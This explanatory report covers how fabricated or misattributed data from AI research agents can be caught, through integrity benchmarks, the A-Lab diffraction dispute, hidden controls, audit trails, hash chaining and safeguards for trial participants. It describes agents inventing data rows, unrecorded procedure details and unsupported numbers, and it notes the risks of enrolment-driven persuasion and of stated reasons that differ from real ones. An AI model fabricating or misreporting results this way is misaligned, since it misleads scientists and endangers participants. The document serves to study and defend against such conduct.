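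The 80 per cent figure describes ten tasks and one model that is now old, although writers often quote it as a general rate. With so few tasks, the 95 per cent interval runs from 44 to 97 per cent. A language model also made the eight judgements, although human experts shared its low opinion of the work and rated the papers' soundness at 4.4 out of 10. The experts mostly read the papers and caught results that defied common sense, such as random guessing that scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The model could also read the code and logs, and it found more cases.

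Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, built 33 tasks that no agent could complete honestly, so the right response was to stop and explain why. They ran seven models on every task, and human annotators found outright misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs, or 15.6 per cent. Less serious problems brought the total to 34.2 per cent. Because every task was designed this way, these rates don't show how often agents fabricate in ordinary work.

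Three of the tasks came with an empty data file. All seven models generated synthetic data for each of them and differed only in whether they disclosed it. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the fewest misconduct verdicts, with one. In that run, it received a file of machine sensor readings with column headings but no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that weren't in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

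When Yang and colleagues removed the wording that pressed the agents to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6 to 3.2 per cent. The agents generated synthetic data as often as before, but they usually disclosed it. A laboratory can therefore reduce hidden fabrication by telling its agents that stopping is acceptable. The laboratory must still check for synthetic data, because a warning in the agent's report can easily be lost when someone copies the table into a slide.

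Newer models do better, but most still fail a strict check. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 unsolved computational problems from scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, and had nine agents write a paper on each. The instructions required every number in a paper to match a log entry. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, usually because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted the records. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

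A paper failed if it missed any criterion. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also scored highest. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a model from a different company. That model ranked the agents' makers in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the count of 114 depends heavily on the judge.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. In the pain trial, this would be like reporting the week 8 average as the result for week 12. Such errors are hard to catch automatically. A program that only checked whether a reported number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed ones.

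They therefore wrote a program that also checks whether the words around a number match its source. Human annotators agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only 23 per cent of the numbers it examined, and annotators could trace most of the rest as well. A missing certificate is a reason for a person to check the number, but it would be unfair to treat it as evidence of fabrication. A language model given the same job recognised more of the genuine numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

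### From computing to the wet laboratory

All of these experiments took place on computers, so their rates can't be applied directly to a laboratory that handles real samples. King points out that the physical world doesn't try to deceive the scientist who studies it. An instrument normally records its own readings in a file that the agent didn't write, so a reading the agent invents won't match that file.

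Laboratory agents probably also tend to fill gaps, because they too run code that can fail to fetch a file. They may also fill gaps in a procedure. In one task, Yang and colleagues gave models an incomplete laboratory notebook for making copper nanoparticles, with the gaps clearly marked, and asked for a full procedure. Kimi 2.5 Pro filled in details such as a centrifuge speed and a solvent, and attributed them to the literature. If a robot had followed that procedure, the instruments would have produced genuine readings of an experiment that nobody had designed.

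Physical experiments are also harder to check. Anyone with the code and data can rerun a computing experiment, often within hours, but repeating a chemical synthesis takes new materials and time on the equipment.

### The A-Lab's 41 materials

The best-documented dispute over results from a self-driving laboratory involved real measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) described Berkeley's A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products. Purpose-built machine-learning software, rather than a general language model, chose the recipes and interpreted the measurements. The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

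The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal's regularly spaced atoms scatter X-rays into peaks at particular angles. In a step called Rietveld refinement, software then adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated peaks match the measured ones. A good match doesn't prove the model is right, because different crystals can produce almost identical peaks.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on social media soon after publication, then began working with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), their team examined 43 products, the original 41 and two more that the A-Lab group had made with human help.

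Their main objection was about how the atoms were arranged. The A-Lab's targets came from computer predictions that gave each kind of atom its own fixed positions, but in many real crystals two metals share the same positions at random. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, should have produced an extra peak near 21.1 degrees if its magnesium and nickel atoms were ordered as predicted. The peak was missing, and the rest of the pattern fitted a disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists had studied for years. Five other products were probably known compounds related to the pigment Naples yellow.

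The A-Lab had classed 36 of the 43 products as full successes, which meant that the target made up more than half of the material. Leeman and colleagues found errors in 35 of them, and some had several:

- In 24 cases, there was no evidence for the predicted ordering, and a known disordered version existed.
- In 18, the calculated peaks fitted the measured ones very poorly.
- In 8, the team had used a different structure for the fit from the one it had predicted.
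- In 3, the compound was correctly identified but already listed in a standard database.

"Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. But the paper relied on measurements reconstructed from published graphs, and acknowledged that these were poorer than the data in the original files.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, had already replied to Palgrave's first comments in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reported that Ceder gave more data to argue that the A-Lab had made the compounds, but accepted that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what the best human could.

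In 2026, *Nature* published a correction by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. The team had reanalysed every diffraction pattern by hand to check whether any known substance other than the target could explain the peaks, and outside reviewers had assessed the work. *Author Correction* reports that this confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, while the other four couldn't be settled by X-ray diffraction alone. The team dropped one further compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

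| | As published in 2023 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Title refers to | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |

Both sides of the dispute cite the number 36, but for different sets of compounds. The critics' 36 were the products that the A-Lab had rated more than half pure, including the two that needed human help. The 36 in the correction are those in which the reanalysis found any of the target, and many of these samples also contain prominent by-products.

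The two sides were also partly answering different questions. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered. It also notes that other researchers had already reported many of the targets, or compounds closely related to them. So the A-Lab may well have made most of its targets without discovering any new materials.

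The robots in this case mixed real powders and the instrument recorded real peaks, so proving that every file was authentic would not have exposed the mistake. Chemists found it by asking whether something already known could explain the peaks.

### Instrument files and stored samples

The simplest protection against invented readings is for each instrument to write its files straight to storage that the agent can read but not change. Each number in a report then links to a file, and a person or a separate program recalculates a sample of the numbers. Tamper-evident logs give similar protection to the record of the agent's own actions.

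Audits of AI-written papers work similarly. In *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 papers, reviewers check each paper against its code, logs and raw output. *ScientistOne* (2026) adds a check in which a language model compares a paper's description of its method with what the code does. Such audits can be narrow. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports an audit that found no substantive mismatch in a report's code names, settings, figures and citations, but cautions that this doesn't replace checking each claim.

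An agent's results should show which readings are missing. Across the A-Lab's stations, the average rate of equipment exceptions was about 3.9 per cent over a year and a half. If a similar share of readings failed on a plate of 384 wells, the results table should have about 15 empty cells. If the agent fills those cells with the average of the neighbouring wells, the values are fabricated unless it labels them as estimates.

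An authentic file proves that the instrument measured something, but not that it measured the right sample. If a robot swaps two plates, every file will be genuine, but half the conclusions may be wrong. Laboratories therefore keep labelled portions of their samples to measure again, preferably with a different technique. For example, researchers could examine stored samples of the A-Lab's four inconclusive compounds with an electron microscope. But some samples decay or get used up in the first measurement, and researchers can't store a patient's pain to measure it again later.

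### Blanks and hidden controls

A blank contains everything except the substance under test, so it should give a reading near zero. A positive control contains a known amount and should give a known reading. Together they show whether an instrument is contaminated or badly calibrated. They can also expose invented data if the agent doesn't know which samples are blanks or controls, because a made-up value that looks plausible for an ordinary sample will usually be wrong for a blank.

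To use hidden controls, someone outside the agent's control prepares them, gives them ordinary sample numbers and keeps the key. After the agent submits its results, that person compares the control readings with the expected values. If the agent invented the whole plate, even a few controls should reveal it. Occasional invention is harder to catch. If 10 per cent of the readings are invented at random, the chance that at least one of eight hidden controls is among them is

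1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires 29 controls, each taking a place that could have held a real sample.

Hidden controls can also test interpretation. If someone had given the A-Lab a known disordered compound labelled like any other sample, the software might have reported it as a new ordered one, and the team could have found the problem before publication. Such controls catch only the mistakes that somebody thinks to test for. They also don't detect selective reporting, because an agent can measure every control correctly and still leave out samples with disappointing results.

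A sponsor can test its checking software by planting known errors in a copy of the trial database and seeing whether the software finds them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses this method to test how well an automated auditor checks scientific data.

### Source data verification

In a trial, the source data might be a nurse's note, a laboratory printout or a patient's entry in an app. In source data verification, a monitor working for the sponsor compares these original records with the trial database. If a pain score is 2 in the database but 7 in the patient's diary, the monitor asks the hospital to explain the difference. Checking every entry is expensive, so sponsors often check the most important ones, such as the primary endpoint and serious side effects, and only a sample of the rest.

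Comparing the database with the source records catches copying errors and entries with no underlying observation, provided that the agent didn't also write the source records. Suppose an agent phones participants, asks about their pain and saves only a one-line summary. A participant says "seven", but the agent records a 2. That summary is the earliest surviving record, and the database matches it, so the monitor finds nothing wrong. Keeping a recording of the call, if the participant agreed to it, would preserve an independent source. Asking the participant to confirm the number on screen would also work.

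Verification is also weak at catching misinterpreted data. If one hospital's scale runs in the opposite direction from the others, a score of 8 will still match between the hospital's record and the agent's dataset. The monitor will notice the problem only by reading the questionnaire as well as the number.

### Statistical forensics

Some false numbers are mathematically impossible. The GRIM test, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe among earlier methods, checks whether a reported average could come from the stated number of people. If 20 people each give one whole-number pain score, the average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. An average of 3.45 or 3.50 is possible, but 3.47 is not. The test catches fewer false averages as the number of scores grows. The pain trial averages seven daily scores from each of 98 people, so possible averages are 1/686 apart, and every value with two decimal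 places passes.

Another tool, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. When researchers ran it on about 250,000 p-values, roughly half of the psychology papers they came from had at least one inconsistency. Most of these inconsistencies were presumably careless mistakes rather than fraud, so finding one is a reason to ask for the data. Made-up data can also pass the check. If an agent's code generates random scores and analyses them correctly, the average and the p-value will agree.

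Statisticians can check the individual scores for duplicated rows, odd patterns of digits or too little variation. In the pain trial, scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, so a standard deviation of 0.5 among one hospital's 20 patients would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But the hospital might have treated unusually similar patients, or its staff might have misunderstood the scale. Statistics can direct a monitor to that hospital, but the monitor then has to check the source data. Comparisons between hospitals are much less useful if the same agent handles the data at all of them, because a shared fault won't make any one hospital stand out.

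### Repetition elsewhere

All the checks above rely partly on records or samples from the original laboratory. In an independent repetition, another group follows the written protocol with its own materials, instruments and staff. If the first result was invented, the second group is unlikely to get the same one. Repetition also tests whether the protocol is complete, since a missing temperature or an invented solvent will often cause problems for the second group.

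A failed repetition doesn't prove that anyone fabricated data. The pain trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one-point benefit, so an identical second trial would miss that benefit one time in five. A successful repetition can mislead too. If a second laboratory had followed the A-Lab's recipes and used the same software to interpret the peaks, it would probably have made the same known compounds and misidentified them in the same way. The second laboratory therefore needs to use a different method of measurement or interpretation where it can.

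Outside groups can't repeat every experiment that an automated laboratory runs. Scientific American reported that the A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Laboratories therefore have to choose which experiments to have repeated outside, and the strongest candidates are those whose results will determine what gets tested in people.

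## What must the record of an agent's work contain?

When nobody repeats an experiment, an outsider has to check it from the record. EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) defines an audit trail as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record that lets someone reconstruct how data were created, changed or deleted. If an inspector notices that a pain score in the trial database was changed from 7 to 2, the audit trail should show which account made the change, when, and what reason the user gave.

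When a nurse makes a change, an inspector can read the record and also ask the nurse about it. Asking an agent is much less useful, because a language model retains nothing from a session except what software has stored, and it will write a plausible explanation whether or not the stored information supports it. So an agent's record has to contain the details that a person could have supplied later from memory.

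### The rules for electronic records

In the United States, the main rules are in 21 CFR Part 11, the federal regulation on electronic records and signatures. Its central section, eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, covers systems whose owners control who has access. It requires time-stamped audit trails of "operator entries and actions". Changes must not hide earlier values, and organisations must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it describes. They must also check that users have authority for their actions, and hold people accountable for what is done under their electronic signatures.

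The EMA guideline is more detailed. It requires an audit trail that shows changes field by field, in a form people can read, and that ordinary users cannot switch off. It covers AI that recruits participants, checks eligibility or sorts side effects into categories, but leaves any extra requirements for AI to a possible later annex.

The international standard for good clinical practice is E6(R3), issued by ICH, the council in which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) is the current European text, and its section on data governance has applied since July 2025. It fits agents better than the American wording about operators because it defines an audit trail as covering "manual or automated" actions and requires each correction to be attributed to the person or computerised system that made it.

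All three are based on a set of criteria called ALCOA, after the initials of the first five. The EMA uses an extended list of ten, called ALCOA++.

| Criterion | What it asks of the data | How an agent can strain it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record names the person or system that produced them | The agent works through a nurse's login |
| Legible | People can read them in context | The log is thousands of lines of computer code |
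| Contemporaneous | Someone or something recorded them at the time | The agent writes up the whole day's work in the evening |
| Original | They are the first capture, or a certified copy | The agent saves a summary and discards the recording |
| Accurate | They match the observation | The agent fills a gap with a plausible value |
| Complete | They include the context and all changes | The log omits the documents that the agent consulted |
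| Consistent | Definitions stay the same throughout | The agent classifies the same side effect differently on two days |
| Enduring | They survive for the required period | Clearing a chat deletes part of the record |
| Available | Reviewers can get them when needed | Part of the log is on the model provider's servers |
| Traceable | Reviewers can follow every change | A number passes through four agents before it reaches the database |

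### Whose action was it?

The EMA bans shared accounts. Every account must have a named owner, and anyone looking at the record must be able to tell machine accounts from people's accounts. An agent that works through a nurse's login breaks these rules even if the nurse agreed to it, because if the agent changes a score from 7 to 2, the database will show that the nurse did it. The agent needs its own account, with only the permissions its task requires.

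The record must name the agent that acted and the person responsible for it. In the Toronto laboratory, Liu and colleagues recorded the agent's identity and the owner of the project's online workspace, or "room". Several researchers can share a room, so a full record would also name the person who typed the request, who may not be the owner.

An investigator signs to confirm that a site's data are accurate and complete. If an agent can sign from the investigator's account, the signature no longer shows that a doctor looked at the data. The simplest protection is never to give an agent anyone's signing credentials.

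Two of EMA's other rules limit what an agent may enter or change. Sponsors may not change data from investigators or participants, by hand or automatically, unless the investigator authorises it. If the sponsor's agent finds a pain score of 70 on a scale from 0 to 10, it can send the hospital a query but can't change the score to 7. Software also may not fill in a form in advance, except with fixed values that it calculates from earlier entries, such as body surface area. This appears to rule out a popular design in which the agent drafts an answer and a nurse confirms it.

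Administrator accounts are a particular risk because their users can often turn off the audit trail or edit the database behind it. EMA wants the people who hold these accounts to be independent of the trial. An agent using one to repair a software fault could change a patient's data without leaving a record, even if it did not intend to hide the change.

### Which record is the original?

When an agent phones a participant about their pain, the call can produce an audio recording, then a transcript, a summary and finally a number in the database. The EMA treats the first permanent data a system captures as the source data, so if the system saves only the summary, the summary becomes the source data.

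The guideline allows a system to discard unprocessed data if the processing is integral to the system and someone can validate it. This makes sense for a thermometer that converts a voltage into a temperature, but it is much harder to justify for a language model, which might record "seven today, two yesterday" as a 2.

### Steps that may come out differently

An auditor may be unable to reproduce an agent's results, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the provider may have withdrawn the model before the audit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that an agent's code and result files help an auditor only if an independent party can reconstruct the run that produced them.

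The record should contain the model's outputs, because rerunning the model may not reproduce them. Suppose an agent read 98 diaries and labelled each one "better" or "worse". An auditor can feed the stored labels into the ordinary software that came next and check that it gives the reported result. Rerunning the model is still useful as a test of stability. If a diary gets its original label in 19 of 20 reruns, that label is fairly stable, but the trial shouldn't depend on a label that recurs in only 11.

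### What to record beyond the usual fields

An ordinary audit trail records who changed what, when and why. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that when a model's output affects an experiment, the record may also need the model's version, its exact input and settings, any estimate of confidence, the decision rule and the action that followed. For an agent that uses tools, the additional fields are:

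- Model: the provider, exact version and settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is.
- Instructions: the full text of the standing instructions and of the user's request.
- Retrieved material: every document and data file the agent read, with its version.
- Tool calls: each command with its exact values, and the reply.
- Outputs: everything the model produced, including proposals that other software rejected.
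- Approvals: who approved what, when, and what they saw when they did.
- Overrides: any change a person made to the agent's proposal or limits, with the old and new values.

The last field would have helped in Toronto, where the injection limit changed without a new approval. An auditor comparing the approval with the campaign record would find two different limits and need an entry that explains the difference.

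*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that the record should not only list events but also connect each claim in a report to the files that support it. This would help with the most common error in the agent-written papers described earlier, which was reporting a real number from the wrong experiment.

Here is an invented entry for a harmless step, modelled on the Toronto instrument. The agent asks to measure a solvent blank.

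| Field | Entry 2 |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 March 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
| Acting account | lcms-agent-01 (machine account) |
| Responsible person | M. Osei |
| Model | Example Model 4.2, build 0318, temperature 0.7 |
| Standing instructions | Version 7, full text in file I-7 |
| Request | M. Osei, 13:58: "Check for carry-over before the next sample" |
| Material read | Plate map, version 3; result file for well E4 |
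| Tool call | Inject 0.2 microlitres from well G4, method LC-7, version 2 |
| Automatic checks | Well allowed; method allowed; 6 of 20 injections used |
| Approval | Entry 1, M. Osei, 09:30 |
| Stated reason | "A blank will show whether E4 left residue in the instrument" |
| Override | None |
| Reply | Instrument accepted the request, job 118 |

An agent's request for a measurement and the measurement belong in separate entries, because the request is recorded when the agent makes it and the data file arrives several minutes later.

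### Hash chaining

Someone could still edit the entry afterwards. A hash function, H, turns any text or file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text that produces the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

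h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Suppose that after the campaign someone changes the limit in entry 1 from 20 injections to 30. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. M. Osei approves up to 20 injections | 8c1f | 52e9 |
| 2. The agent requests a blank | b704 | 0da6 |
| 3. The instrument saves the data file | 3e9a | f418 |

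Entries 2 and 3 haven't changed, but their fingerprints have, because each fingerprint depends on the one before. An inspector who received 3e9a on the day can recalculate the chain, get f418 instead, and know that someone has altered the record.

The inspector's copy is essential because a person who controls the whole log can change entry 1 and recalculate every fingerprint, leaving no visible fault in the chain. They could also delete entry 3, since the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. The laboratory therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside its control.

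Even then, the chain proves only that the entries haven't changed since the outsider received the fingerprint. It can't show that they were true, or that the system logged everything. If the agent invents a pain score and the software logs it, the chain will preserve the false score.

None of the three sets of rules specifically requires hash chaining. EMA's guideline comes closest. It bars sponsors from ever having exclusive control of trial data. Normally an independent company holds the data or the investigator keeps a copy, but EMA accepts that an independent tamper-proof ledger may offer comparable security.

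Chaining also conflicts slightly with privacy. ICH E6(R3) allows people to edit an audit trail in rare cases, such as when it accidentally includes a participant's personal information, if they log the edit and the reason. But removing a name from a chained log invalidates every later fingerprint. It is easier to store personal details in a separate file from the start and put only a reference to that file in the chain.

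### Systems that researchers have tested

Provenance is the history of how a result came about. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends an existing web standard for provenance to also cover prompts, model responses and tool calls. The software links these to the ordinary data in a single graph. A user can trace a decision back to the sensor readings behind it or find everything an error affected.

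Souza and colleagues demonstrated this on a workflow that imitates a planned metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An agent running on GPT-4o chooses the settings for each layer, and each choice feeds into the next. If the agent makes a mistake on layer 2, the graph shows which later decisions used it. The evaluation was preliminary. They showed five kinds of question that people can answer using the graph, but didn't measure how reliably people can use it to find real errors. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

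In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) tested provenance on a working instrument at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A single scientist directed a team of agents, built with Claude Code, that used X-rays to map films of tiny particles. One agent led the team, and others ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. The system kept every message from the three sessions, which lasted more than 50 hours in total.

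An audit program then reconstructed who proposed each idea, who made each decision, and who introduced, noticed and fixed each error. It labelled the messages without seeing who sent them, and accepted a link between two events only if at least two of three AI checks confirmed it.

The scientist wrote less than 1 per cent of the text but made about a third of the decisions on ideas that the team settled in a later message. Between 59 and 68 per cent of the corrections involved more than one participant. A record that named a single author for each result or measured contributions by length would therefore often have been misleading.

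The record must contain the positions that the instrument actually reached as well as the commands it was given. In one case, the lead agent confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was 0.01 millimetres, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements were still on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. Another agent then corrected the code. A log of only the settings would have shown the wrong spacing.

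The second session shows the risk of letting agents write the record of their own work. The lead agent's conversation grew too long for the model to process, so the software condensed it 21 times, compared with once or twice in each of the other sessions. The other agents had to correct many of the lead agent's statements about their work, and Luthra and colleagues suggest that the condensing may have contributed to these errors. If the lead agent had written the official record at the end of the day, it would have relied on this repeatedly condensed version of the conversation.

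A person who checked samples of the audit's reconstructed chains of events agreed with 62 to 86 per cent of them, depending on the type of chain and the session. Two OpenAI models agreed with 79 to 94 per cent. These rates are high enough to describe how a team works, but too low to blame one agent for one mistake. The study also covers only one scientist at one instrument, and outsiders can freely read only an edited excerpt of the audit record.

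The Toronto system keeps an ordered list of every tool call with its values and result. Clearing the chat resets the agent's reasoning log, but the record of its actions survives. Liu and colleagues list a single log of preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions as future work. The count of 12 refusals given earlier is incomplete because one more occurred after the team exported the log.

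### A stated reason may not be the real one

One of the queries in Souza and colleagues' demonstration is for the reasoning behind the agent's decision, and the graph returns the model's response. That response may differ from what drove the decision. For example, an auditor who read only one agent's log from the immigration experiment might have seen a sound statistical reason and missed the influence of the belief the agent was assigned.

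Luthra and colleagues state that they infer corrections from observable events, "not internal reasoning". They also cite a study of microscope records which found that researchers couldn't fully recover the reasons for decisions afterwards. The agent's explanation is therefore worth saving at the time, as long as the record labels it as a stated reason.

An auditor can sometimes test the agent's explanation for an action. In the sample entry, the agent said it asked for a blank because well E4 might have left residue. The auditor could run the same model 20 times on the same material, but with the E4 result replaced by one from a very weak sample and the request to check for carry-over removed. If the agent still asks for a blank just as often, residue probably wasn't the reason. This test requires a working copy of the model, which the laboratory may no longer have.

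### More entries than anyone can read

AutoDNA's longest run included 11,382 hardware operations over eight and a half days. A reviewer who spent one minute on each operation would need about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Both EMA and ICH E6(R3) accept that people can't read everything, and call for planned reviews that focus on the most important data, such as the primary endpoint and serious side effects.

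Some familiar warning signs don't work for agents. EMA suggests looking for data entered at unexpected hours, which might mean that someone at a hospital invented them at home, but agents routinely work at night. Refused commands, repeated attempts and changes to limits are more informative. Reviewers could read the 12 refusals in Toronto in a few minutes, but they wouldn't find the change to the injection limit there, because no check refused it. They therefore also need to look at every override.

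Software can search the rest. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes an agent that turns a question in ordinary language into a search of the provenance records. The agent can misinterpret the question or miss an entry, so its answers should link to the original entries for a person to check. An AI reviewer can also raise false alarms, as happened in the earlier test with planted flaws.

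### Logs that reveal who got the medicine

The EMA warns that an audit trail can break a trial's blinding if blinded staff can read it. The risk is greater with agents because a complete record includes everything the agent retrieved. Suppose an agent manages the tablet supply and looks up participant 31 in the randomisation list. If its log stores the whole reply, anyone who reads the log learns participant 31's group, and perhaps everyone else's.

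Leaving out material that reveals participants' treatment groups would make the record incomplete. The sponsor can instead keep it in a restricted store, put only a reference to it in the general log, and assign a reviewer who has no contact with participants or the staff who assess them. The agent that manages tablets should be separate from the one that talks to participants, and the two should share no memory or logs. Otherwise the second agent could learn the treatment groups from the first and phrase its questions about pain differently for people on the medicine.

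If the information leaks, ICH E6(R3) requires the sponsor to document the leak and assess how it affects the trial's results. The sponsor therefore also needs a record of which people and agents opened the log.

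## How are trial participants protected when agents help run a trial?

A good record lets an inspector work out afterwards what an agent did, but participants also need protection while the trial is running. Suppose a woman has long-standing back pain and her hospital is recruiting for the imaginary pain trial. An agent could affect her at six points.

| Step | What the agent may do | How it could harm her | Who decides |
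|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Search her records and flag her as possibly eligible | It misses her kidney disease, and the medicine injures her | The investigator |
| Consent | Explain the study and answer her questions | It plays down a risk | She does, after talking to the investigator or trained staff |
| Scheduling | Book visits and send reminders | It postpones a blood test meant to catch liver damage early | The trial coordinator, or the investigator if the new date breaks the protocol |
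| Side effects | Ask about symptoms and pass on her answers | It files chest pain under indigestion | The investigator |
| Safety reports | Draft the report from her records | It leaves out another medicine she takes | The investigator judges how serious the event is, and the sponsor's safety doctor also assesses the cause |
| Dose | Suggest a pause or a lower dose | It relies on an old blood test and suggests no change | The investigator, within the protocol |

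At all six steps, an agent may raise a concern by itself, but only a person may dismiss one. This is because false reassurance can lead to a participant's death, whereas a needless alarm usually takes only a phone call to resolve.

### Screening errors in both directions

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Enabled GPT-4 for Clinical Trial Screening* (2024), Unlu, Shin and colleagues tested a tool that finds relevant passages in doctors' notes and answers a heart-failure trial's eligibility questions. They compared the answers from the tool and the trial's staff with those of expert clinicians.

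| | Eligible patients correctly accepted (%) | Ineligible patients correctly rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 tool | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| Study staff | 90.1 | 83.6 |

If a tool with these error rates searched 5,000 records, 500 of them from eligible people, it would flag about 740 people, about 275 of them ineligible. An investigator can catch the ineligible people by checking everyone flagged against the original records.

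The tool would also reject about 38 eligible people, and normally nobody would recheck their records. These people would lose the chance to take part, and if most of them have something in common, such as notes from a smaller clinic, the trial's results may not apply to patients like them. Checking 300 of the rejected records at random would turn up about three such mistakes, enough to show roughly how often they happen.

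The same research group then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models* (2025). They divided 4,476 patients almost equally between the two methods. Staff using the tool found 458 eligible patients and enrolled 35, while staff working by hand found 284 and enrolled 19. This is good evidence that the tool speeds up recruitment. It provides little evidence about safety, because 35 enrolments are too few to reveal a rare but dangerous eligibility error.

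### Explaining consent

An agent can answer a prospective participant's questions at any hour, at length and in her own language. But it writes a new answer each time, so the ethics committee can't approve its answers in advance as it does the information sheet. If she asks whether the trial tablets are safe with her blood pressure medicine, a fluent but wrong answer could persuade her to join. An agent rewarded for enrolment would also have an incentive to persuade her against her interests, which would be a form of specification gaming.

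An agent that talks to prospective participants should answer from the approved information sheet, pass medical questions to staff and have no enrolment target. Participants should know that they are talking to software and what happens to their answers. Before they sign, a member of staff can ask them to describe the study in their own words, including what happens if they refuse. Most published tests of language models for consent measure whether the models make forms easier to read, which doesn't show that anyone understood the risks.

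### Watching for side effects

Some of the best evidence on detecting side effects comes from cancer patients taking medicines that activate the immune system, which can then attack healthy organs. *Enhancing Precision in Detecting Severe Immune-Related Adverse Events* (Sun, Heemelaar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could find four types of these reactions in the records of 7,555 hospital admissions, all of which human reviewers had already classified. On average, the model detected 94.7 per cent of the reactions, compared with 68.7 per cent for a search of diagnosis codes. It correctly ruled out the reaction in 93.7 per cent of the admissions without it, about the same as the code search.

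Even at those rates, most alarms would be false because each reaction is rare. If 100 of 10,000 admissions involve a particular reaction, the model would catch about 95 and miss five, but it would also raise about 620 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. A doctor who has dismissed seven false alarms in a row may check the next one less carefully.

The model also had an easier task than an agent that phones participants, because it read notes in which a doctor had usually already recorded the problem. On the phone, the woman in the pain trial might say only that she has been "a bit off", and the agent would have to ask the right question to learn that she has yellow skin or dark urine.

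A mistake at this stage also affects the safety report. In the United States, a sponsor generally has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that the medicine may have caused, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. If an agent labels a life-threatening reaction "moderate", even a well-drafted report may reach the regulator late or not at all.

### Suggesting a dose

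Early-phase trials often raise the dose from one group of participants to the next. Under a common rule called 3+3, three people take a dose, and the next group gets a higher one if none of them has a severe side effect. If one does, three more people take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if all three are free of severe side effects. With two or more in the first three, the increases stop. If each person has a probability p of a severe side effect, the chance of moving up is

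(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

At p = 0.4, a dangerous dose, the chance of giving the next group even more is about 31 per cent. If an agent misses a quarter of the severe side effects, the rule works as if p were 0.3, and that chance rises to about 49 per cent. This happens even if the agent never suggests a dose and the trial follows its rule exactly, so a person who approves the increase has to look at the participants' records as well as the calculation.

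### FDA's real-time trials

FDA wants to see such side effects sooner, and on 28 April 2026 it announced two "real-time" cancer trials that report agreed safety signals and endpoints to the agency while they run. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a mid-stage trial in people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is an early trial in small cell lung cancer. By then, FDA had received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial through Paradigm Health, a technology company, while Amgen was still choosing its hospitals. FDA had therefore shown that it could receive data from a trial in progress, but not that receiving them sooner protects participants.

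Accounts differ on how much of this work AI does. BMJ Group's *US pushes real time clinical trials to eliminate "dead time" in approvals* describes AI sending the agreed signals to reviewers. *FDA launches pilot for real time clinical trials* (Beaney, 2026) describes a Paradigm platform that automates data collection. An expert quoted in Clinical Research News' *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (2026) expects agents inside health records to report safety signals directly to regulators. FDA's announcement mentions improvements in AI but not agents.

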